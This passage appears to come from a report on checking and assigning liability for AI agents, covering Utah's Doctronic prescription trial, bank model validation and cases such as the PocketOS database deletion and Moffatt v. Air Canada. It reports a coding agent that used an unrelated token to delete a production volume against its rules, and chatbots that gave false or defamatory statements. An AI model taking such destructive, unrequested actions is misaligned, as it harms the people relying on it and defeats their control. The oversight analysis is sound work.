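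These results do not show whether the physicians improved on the AI's decisions, because nobody has reported how the patients fared. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate (from 91% to 97%) and could not catch a bad renewal that the first physician had approved. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked the woman about her last blood test, the physician might not notice the omission.

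According to the state's presentation, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but reviewers who read the same incomplete history can make the same mistake. An outside evaluation has begun, and the state has removed one drug from the list.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When physicians and the AI disagreed, the company rated the medical risk as moderate at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to trick the system, but the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Three months is too short for many of the harms that worry the medical board to appear, and the agreement requires Doctronic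 to report only the complaints and bad outcomes it learns of.

Zhang and colleagues also asked three clinicians to review 50 of an AI's diagnostic runs with GLEAN's confidence scores beside each step. The clinicians rated the scores 4.12 out of 5 for clinical usefulness, and one commented that the scores helped them know where to look. No group reviewed the runs without the scores, so the study does not show that GLEAN helped clinicians find more errors.

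### Sign-off or an independent test

The case for a physician's sign-off is that a physician can notice something unusual about a patient, call her and order a blood test, which a product test can't do. Sign-off also puts a licensed person between the AI and the pharmacy. For that reason, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board in a June letter to preserve physician oversight.

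A quick approval of the AI's summary is a much weaker check than a fresh assessment, and it is still expensive. Dinsmore reports that patients pay $4 for a renewal, so the company has a strong reason to stop paying physicians to review each one. One of its founders told the Associated Press that he hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients.

By the third phase, most renewals will have no sign-off. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, so 10,000 renewals include ten dangerous ones. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35%. Even when a reviewer found one, the patient would probably already have the drug. Sampling therefore can't protect most patients from the AI's errors, though it can estimate how often they occur.

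An independent test could measure some of what the physicians cannot. Testers could invent 300 patients, each with a reason not to renew a prescription. One might take lisinopril, which can harm a fetus, and mention that she is pregnant only if the AI asks. If the AI approved none of the 300, its miss rate for those kinds of problem would probably be below 1%. To measure false alarms, testers should also include patients whose prescriptions the AI ought to renew. They could give physicians the same cases to see how much their sign-off adds.

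The evidence Doctronic gave the state before the trial was less relevant because it concerned choosing treatments for new complaints, not noticing that an old treatment has become unsafe. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's founders, its AI matched the clinician's main diagnosis in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed preferred the AI's in 36.1% of them.

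The AI doesn't need to be perfect to be worth using. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks about side effects every time might be safer, even if it misses things a careful doctor would catch. To find out, Utah could randomly assign willing patients to AI or ordinary renewal and compare their blood tests, hospital visits and gaps in treatment after a year.

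Independent evaluators should test the AI before it works without sign-off, and again after any major change. Until then, physicians should keep reviewing every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, with some errors planted among the real cases to measure what they miss. After that, physicians could focus on drugs that need blood tests and on cases where a verifier like GLEAN is uncertain, while still checking a random sample of the rest.

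## Checking AI agents in banking and finance

Large banks already employ staff to look for faults in models that other people built. This practice, called model validation, developed around statistical models for tasks such as lending, long before banks had AI agents. A bank that adopts an agent therefore already has trained checkers with the authority to object, which most shops and clinics lack.

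### How banks validate a model

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Before the lending department relies on the model, validators who did not build it examine its design, data and results. If the model uses a steady salary as the main sign of reliability, its estimates for freelancers may be wrong. If its data come from a boom, they may contain too few defaults to show what happens in a recession.

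Validators test the results by comparing past predictions with what happened, which bankers call backtesting. Say the model gave each of 5,000 loans a 2% chance of default, so the bank expected 100 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10. A total of 110 would be unremarkable, but 130 is about three standard deviations too high, so the model probably underestimates the risk. The validators would also check whether a shared cause, such as a factory closure, led to many of the defaults, since those would not be independent.

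For 15 years the main American text on validation was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have an incentive to be critical and have enough influence to get it changed. Validators lack that incentive if their bonuses depend on loan volume, and they lack influence if the head of lending can overrule them. This kind of influence is close to what engineers call managerial independence. Validators who have it might bar a lending model from handling loans above $50,000 until its builders have fixed it. Internal auditors, who are separate from the builders and the validators, then check that the validators did their job.

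### When the model acts

*SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by Roval AI, says that traditional validation suits a world in which "the model produces a number, the user reads the number" and then the user acts. An agent takes that action itself. Suppose a customer writes, "Pay my plumber the same as last time." The agent finds the plumber among the customer's payees, looks up the last payment, chooses an account and sends $400.

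Validators can test an agent that makes payments by replaying payment requests on a copy of the bank's systems and comparing the final balances with the correct ones, since they can't backtest it against a default rate. They also need to check the agent's steps, because it could pay the right person after skipping the identity check.

An agent also changes more often than a lending model. Its behaviour depends on its language model, its instructions, its tools and the documents it reads. If validation takes six weeks and the bank alters one of these every two weeks, the validators' report will describe a system that has since changed three times. A practical approach is for validators to examine the parts that rarely change, such as a payment limit in ordinary code, as thoroughly as they would a lending model. For the rest, they can write test requests to rerun before each change takes effect,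 like the shop's planted errors.

A bank that buys an agent from a vendor may not know what data the model was trained on, so its validators can assess little of the model's design or data and must rely mostly on its results. The vendor may also update the model without telling the bank, which makes those results out of date. A contract that requires notice of each update would help.

### What changed in April 2026

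On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It still covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendors' products, but it is explicitly non-binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

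The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which excludes simple fixed rules. A system that pays customers' bills might therefore be only partly covered:

| Part of the system | Within the guidance? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical model that scores each transfer for fraud | Yes | It produces a quantitative estimate |
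| The agent that chooses and sends the transfer | No | The guidance excludes agentic AI |
| A rule that holds transfers above $5,000 | No | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |

Validators could follow the guidance and approve the fraud model without noticing that the agent was giving it the wrong payee's name. The model would then produce a sound score for a transfer the customer had not requested.

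The agencies withdrew some older texts at the same time, including a 2021 OCC handbook. According to the website State of AI, the handbook had closed a common loophole by requiring a bank's risk management to match the risk of the function that an AI system supported, even if the system was not formally a model. That requirement would have applied to a payment agent.

The law still applies to agents even though the guidance leaves them out. The OCC expects banks to conduct all their activities, traditional or novel, safely, soundly and in line with applicable laws, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). If an agent sends customers' money to strangers, the bank can't defend itself by pointing out that SR 26-2 doesn't mention agents. But the bank has no official guidance on how much checking would have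 been enough.

The change also fits a wider move towards lighter supervision. The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the agency's revised enforcement policy directs examiners towards problems that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. Under that approach, an examiner would probably care more about an untested payment agent than about a missing validation report.

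### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners, who inspect national banks, a guide to banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54). The title comes from the term a recent executive order uses for all AI. James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin. The OCC discloses that it prepared the guide with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

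The guide covers generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out, but has even less legal force. It sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks and does not call for them to assess themselves against it. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the guide shows what examiners may consider. A bank would therefore be unwise to ignore it when preparing for an examiner's questions.

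The guide has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Banks may classify a use by those consequences, how much power they give the system and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

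This is a sensible way to classify agents, because a bank that sorted its systems by complexity would assign its best validators to the drafting tool and might exempt the agent that makes payments from validation.

### Two agents at one bank

The guide's tiers are illustrative, so a bank can define its own. Morrison Foerster lists the factors that could place a use in a higher or lower tier, including the consequence of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the breadth of its permissions. Suppose a bank has one agent that answers customers' questions and another that moves their money:

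| Factor | Agent that answers questions | Agent that moves money |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | A customer acts on wrong information | Money goes to the wrong person |
| Reversibility | The bank can send a correction if it notices in time | The bank may not get the money back, especially from an instant payment |
| Autonomy | The customer decides what to do with the answer | The agent decides and acts |
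| Data | Published terms and the customer's balance | Balances, payees and payment history |
| Permissions | Can read records | Can send money |

The second agent belongs in a higher tier, but the first can also harm customers. Under American rules, a customer who waits more than 60 days after a statement to report an unauthorised transfer can be liable for later losses. If the agent tells customers they have 90 days, some may lose money. The bank should therefore test answers about deadlines, fees and legal rights more strictly than answers about branch opening hours.

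A new tool can also move an agent into a higher tier, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. If the bank lets the first agent update customers' phone numbers, a fraudster could persuade it to replace a customer's number and then receive the security codes for that account. The OCC's guide therefore suggests assessing a use before launch and again after a material change.

A bank can only check its AI agents if it knows what each one can do. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports lawyer Alexander Boyd's advice to begin by documenting what AI tools are allowed to do, which customer data they can reach and who can shut them down. Boyd also recommends reviewing these controls together with vendor contracts and incident plans, particularly for agents that can change account records or carry out transactions.

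### Approving payments and watching them

The OCC's guide describes two forms of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the agent's autonomy, the consequences of its actions, how many it takes, and whether the bank can undo them.

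The number of actions often determines whether people can review every one. If the agent makes 20,000 transfers a day and each review takes a minute, the bank needs 333 hours of review a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If people review only the 2% of transfers above $5,000, the work takes under seven hours a day. The bank could staff that easily, although the earlier evidence on tired reviewers suggests that it should split the 400 reviews between at least two people.

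For the other 19,600 transfers, someone has to watch the system and have the "practical ability" to stop it in time. The agent sends about 14 transfers a minute. If a supervisor needs two minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, about 28 payments will already have gone. With instant payments, the bank may be unable to recall any of them. A supervisor can limit the damage from a persistent fault, but to stop the first few bad payments the bank needs a rule that acts before the money leaves, such as a delay on transfers to new payees.

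Rare errors can still be expensive. In the earlier break-even example, if one transfer in 10,000 sends $4,000 to a fraudster, the bank or its customers lose $8,000 a day. The guide suggests that monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

### Testing and independent challenge

Testing before launch can't establish how often such rare errors occur. Even after 3,000 test transfers without an error, the true error rate could still be about 0.1%, which would mean 20 wrong payments a day. Validators should therefore add cases designed to make the agent fail, such as two plumbers with the same name, an invoice that contains instructions to the agent, or a payment request that times out after the money has been sent.

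According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of the tests may depend on how material the use is. The team that built the question-answering agent could run most of its tests, with validators checking a sample. For the payment agent, validators should choose the test cases themselves and keep them from the builders.

The guide treats internal audit and independent challenge as part of assurance, which means evidence that the controls still work. It also says that high-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation". Validators challenge the agent, for example by asking why it can pay a new payee without a delay, while internal auditors check whether anyone acted on that challenge. The auditors might find that the validators recommended a delay in March but the agent was still paying new payees instantly in June, which would show that the challenge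 had no effect.

The old idea of effective challenge applies to agents almost unchanged. Validators need to understand the agent, gain nothing from its launch and be able to stop or restrict it. The last condition is harder to meet for a payment agent than for a lending model, because the agent can do damage while a committee discusses the validators' report. A bank could give its head of validation the power to cut the agent's payment limit to zero immediately and let the business appeal afterwards.

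### State examiners, Singapore and the UK

The OCC supervises only some US banks, while state agencies supervise about 79%, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. A state bank and a national bank could therefore face different questions about the same agent.

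Banks can also use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to their industry (Independent Banker, *AI risk management guides for community banks*). It has 230 control objectives (Mushahwar and Rippe, 2026, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*). While a large bank can assign a team to them, a small bank with one risk officer and one purchased agent would do better to start with the few that concern the agent's permissions.

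In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, took a more direct approach by proposing guidelines on AI risk that included AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relied on it. The OCC's main principle doesn't count complexity. A simple payment agent would rate low on complexity, so its overall rating would depend on how heavily the firm weighed impact.

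The UK and the United States both face a dispute over whether general rules are enough. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority chose to rely on rules it already had. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the British authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance and called for practical guidance by the end of the year.

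### Should regulators wait?

The American agencies have a reasonable case for caution. A detailed rule written for the agents of early 2025 would already look dated, and banks might still be spending money to comply with it. In a spring 2026 report, the OCC warned of "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). If validators have not agreed on how to test an agent, a regulator that picks a method now may pick a poor one.

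Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. He accepts that the federal guidance stopped short of rules.

Critics reply that banks are using agents now. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes SR 26-2 for not settling who should govern agents. It proposes testing whether a bank can immediately name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes. Many banks might name a committee instead. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 agentic AI carve-out* estimates that binding guidance on agents is 12 to 36 months away, and notes that banks will be running agents throughout that time. This is one blogger's guess, but in April the agencies were still only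 planning a request for information, which usually comes before a proposal and a final text.

Some critics expect too much of SR 26-2. The guidance is non-binding even for the models it covers, so including agents would have given banks a common reference but no new obligation. A bank that wants to validate its payment agent can already apply the principles. Leaving agents out mainly hurts validators at banks that would rather not validate them. Under the old guidance, a validator who wanted to delay a launch could cite a text that banks generally treated as a requirement. Now the head of payments can answer that the new guidance doesn't apply to agents and that the examiners' guide sets no expectations.

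The speed of change is a good reason to leave test methods out of a rule, but a weaker reason to leave out the principle behind them, because an agent that changes every two weeks needs independent testing more than a lending model that changes once a year. The OCC has also shown that a regulator can write about agents without making the details permanent. It published sixteen components, and promised to update them regularly, less than seven months after the agencies called the technology too novel for their guidance.

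A short binding rule could require someone who did not build an agent to test it before it can move customers' money, and again after any material change. The rule would give this validator the power to stop the agent, and it would apply whichever model the agent uses. The agencies could keep the test methods in a separate guide and revise it as validators learn what works.

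## Who is responsible when an agent errs

Even if no regulator requires anyone to check an AI agent, a court may decide after an accident that someone should have. Several companies may have had the chance. When a coding agent deleted a database at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, four companies could have checked the agent beforehand.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

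On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent hit a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single request, which nobody had to confirm, took nine seconds to wipe the volume that held the production database.

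On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving at their desks. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the request deleted the volume immediately, although customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. But he disputes two of Crane's points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway kept separate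 copies offsite.

Crane was writing roughly 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. The harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work, not the permanent loss of three months of data.

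Crane's best-known evidence is the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation may be accurate, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, so the logged request and the token's permissions are better evidence.

### What each company controlled

No court appears to have ruled on the incident. A lawyer would begin by asking what each company could have done to prevent it:

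| Company | What it controlled | A check it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model provider | How readily the model takes destructive steps that nobody requested | Tests of the model in similar situations before release |
| Cursor, the tool maker | The harness, its standing instructions and its approval settings | A gate that holds destructive commands for a person |
| Railway, the cloud host | The powers of each token, the deletion process and the offsite copies | A delay or a confirmation outside the agent's reach |
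| PocketOS, the deployer | Where the agent ran, which files it could read and which backups existed | A narrower token, kept where the agent could not find it |

The rental businesses controlled none of this.

PocketOS and Cursor had both given the agent written safety rules, but the rules were not verifiers because they could not block anything. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) points out that the agent broke its instructions without exceeding the access it had been given. A gate in Cursor might have missed the deletion too, since the agent sent it as an ordinary web request. Delaying the deletion at Railway would have worked however the request arrived.

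### When an AI speaks for a company

The simplest cases involve an AI that gives someone false information. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, as the law firm Lerners describes, but he did not read it. Air Canada refused the refund.

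Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that it had been careless, that he had reasonably relied on the statement, and that he had lost money as a result. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions", according to Mondaq's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link.

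The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him $650.88 in damages. It found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Regular independent checks of the chatbot's answers against the fare policy would probably have found the error, or at least given Air Canada evidence of care to offer. If the airline had found the error and left the chatbot running, its position would have been worse.

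This small-claims decision does not bind other courts. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, since a company is responsible for the information on its website whether a person, a script or a model produced it.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, included statements that a Munich publishing house was known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. The publisher and a related company sued, and on 28 May 2026 a German regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

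German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to what other websites publish, so the search engine generally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. But the court decided that the overview was Google's own statement, because it drew conclusions that appeared in none of the linked pages. To get an order requiring Google to stop, the publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault.

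Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

The court also said that Google could have checked the overview without investigating the publishers, by comparing it with the pages on which it was based. One of the main sources, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers, so even a search for their names would have exposed the problem. The publishers complained on 2 February and again through Google's online form. Google asked for more information on 24 February, but according to the court it never made the comparison.

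A check would not have been a defence to this order, because the order did not require fault. It could still have prevented the false statement, and it would matter in a claim for damages, for which German law generally requires intent or negligence. By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews had changed and warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. This did not satisfy the court, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that the old statements would return.

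The law in Germany is still unsettled. Google announced that it would appeal the ruling that made it directly liable, Reuters reported on 12 June (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). Vetrugno (2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*) sees the courts converging on direct liability and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But this looks more like a split, because a Berlin court decided in early June, in a different context, that AI overviews are just another form of search result (The Decoder, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question.

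### Negligence when an agent acts

The PocketOS agent destroyed something rather than misleading anyone into a purchase, so a claimant would have to bring a different kind of claim. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the expected loss it would prevent:

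B < P × L

Here P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Suppose one volume in 100,000 is mistakenly deleted each year, at an average cost of $50,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per volume. If a 48-hour delay prevents nearly all of that loss and costs the host 5 cents per volume, omitting the delay is careless. The break-even rule for a checking layer makes the same comparison in more detail. The main difference is that a court counts losses to other people, which a company may leave out.

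A company can be liable for failing to take a precaution even if nobody else in its industry takes it. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm that a radio would have warned it about. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still held the company responsible. Standards for agents are changing quickly, so care that looks reasonable now may look negligent later, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

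The 48-hour deletion delay on Railway's own dashboard would be strong evidence against the company, because it showed that the precaution was practical. Railway knew that the other deletion route had no such delay. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told a customer whose volume had been deleted on about 13 April that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The employee also pointed out that this was in the documentation, which would help Railway argue that PocketOS should have known.

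Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to these requests, as it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). In American federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a later repair like this to prove negligence. Lawmakers wanted companies to fix dangers without fearing that the fix would be treated as an admission of fault.

PocketOS would face questions about its own care, since it left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. Many American courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If PocketOS lost $100,000 and a court found it 40% at fault, it would recover at most $60,000. It might recover nothing in negligence, because many states leave purely financial losses to contract law.

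An independent check affects a company's position when its agent deletes something by mistake. A company that tested its check on planted errors has evidence of care, even if the check missed this error. A company with no check has to explain why an inexpensive one wasn't worth having. A company is in the worst position if its check flagged the deletion and an employee approved it without looking, because the log is proof that the company was warned.

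A company may be tempted not to check its agent at all, so that no warning exists to be used against it. This would be a poor strategy, because a claimant can use the missing check as evidence of carelessness. But the company might still prefer to argue about what it should have known than to have a log showing what it did know. Courts could reduce the temptation by giving real weight to careful testing when the test records are complete.

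Negligence law also gives nothing to people harmed by errors that slip past a verifier a court considers reasonable, and better checking cannot eliminate all such errors. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the possibility that negligence is the wrong framework for agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

### Product liability

Product liability concerns defects in the product rather than the company's conduct. In the United States, a claimant may argue that an agent had a defective design, lacked safeguards or came without adequate warnings. Florida's attorney general has used this approach in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. Many courts expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, which can be the same product with a missing check added. In a claim against Cursor, that check might be a gate that holds every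 deletion until a person approves it. However, a court may not accept that an online service is a product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

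A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This is hard to do for an agent whose workings only the manufacturer can see, so the directive helps in two ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
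- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely.

A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that it ran an independent check. The check may still help show that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and its records would be useful if a court orders disclosure. The manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though countries can restrict this defence. The defence fails if a known test would have revealed the defect. If the manufacturer runs that test and ignores the result, it may also be liable for failing to supply a safety update.

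The directive would not have helped PocketOS. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even in part. A family whose agent erased its photographs could have a claim, but a car rental business that lost its bookings could not. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as a refund that an agent sent to the wrong person.

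Claimants in the EU still rely on national law for those losses. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The autonomy defence

In California, defendants can no longer argue, as Air Canada did, that a chatbot is responsible for itself. AB 316, a state law that took effect on 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

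The law removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If a rental business sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS couldn't defend itself by blaming Claude's independent decision. It could still argue that it had no reason to foresee the deletion, or that Railway was more at fault, and the rental business would have to prove its case.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has made a similar argument. Brinsa reports that on 25 September 2026 he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when companies had claimed an AI escaped human control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. His argument does not fit the PocketOS case well, because nobody told the agent to delete anything. But people did give it the access, and the FTC could reasonably start with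 that decision.

Ferguson doesn't want to hold providers liable for everything their products do. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Advertising an independent check that a company doesn't run would be closer to the DoNotPay case. His remarks indicate how the agency may act, but they aren't a binding rule.

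The Trump administration is also relying on lawsuits instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm.

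This approach works only if plaintiffs can win their lawsuits. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Two proposals from October would change that, though neither is law. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A developer with a well-tested safeguard could argue under the senators' bill that it had done enough, but under Trahan's the safeguard would reduce the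 number of claims and would not be a defense against them.

### How contracts move the cost

The companies in the PocketOS chain had contracts with one another, and the terms of those contracts may matter more than any of these rules. In a contract claim, the injured company must prove that the other side made a promise, broke it and caused a loss. It usually doesn't have to prove that the other side was careless.

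A vendor can commit to an independent check in its contract. If Cursor had promised that no deletion would run without a person's approval, the deletion would have been a breach even if Cursor had been careful. Crane quotes documentation saying that Cursor's guardrails "can stop" commands that might destroy a production system. That wording describes an ability and may not be a promise that the guardrails will always work. A buyer who relies on such a feature should ask for a firmer commitment and test results.

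Software suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees and exclude lost data and profits. If PocketOS paid a supplier $40 a month under such terms and lost $30,000, it could recover at most $480. Larger customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover claims from outsiders. Doctronic, for example, agreed to cover claims against the Utah offices that approved its prescription trial.

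Frankfurt Kurnit points out in PYMNTS that these terms bind only the parties, not consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that controlled the agent in practice. An online shop that agrees not to sue the agent's supplier over wrong refunds still has to answer to its own customers.

### What insurers exclude and what they test

A company can also pay an insurer to take the risk, but ordinary policies may no longer cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. A shop should therefore check its policy before giving an agent access to customers'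 addresses.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering agents, because one fault can cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $1 million, and a bill of $2 million would be very unusual. If all the shops use the same model and one faulty update can hit them all together, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $100 million. Independent checks at each shop would help, but less so if the checks all used the same judge model.

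Some insurers now tie cover to testing. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, began to offer cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It tests a model first and pays for losses if performance later falls well below the tested level. In the company's example, a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. A small decline might not trigger a payment, and the original 5% of errors would not. AIUC, which is behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents, was also set up to combine outside assessment with insurance.

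An insurer that pays for errors has a stronger reason to test honestly than an assessor who only collects a fee. The insurer can also charge a company less if the company's verifier has a proven detection rate. But the insurer needs reliable data on how often agents fail, and such data is scarce. The insurance policy should state which changes to the system require a new test.

### Deployer, provider or cheapest checker

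People disagree about who should pay when each of several companies could have prevented an error. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) would start with the deployer, arguing that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires human writers is liable for their mistakes, and he thinks it would be perverse to excuse it because it chose a cheaper AI instead.

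This rule is easy for victims to use, since the customer with the broken lamp knows the shop's name but not which model it runs. The rule also gives the shop a reason to limit its agents' powers and check their work. But a small deployer can't inspect a model or rewrite a cloud host's software. Crane stresses that PocketOS bought the most capable model and gave it explicit safety rules. That didn't excuse leaving the token on disk, but most of the dangerous design was outside his control.

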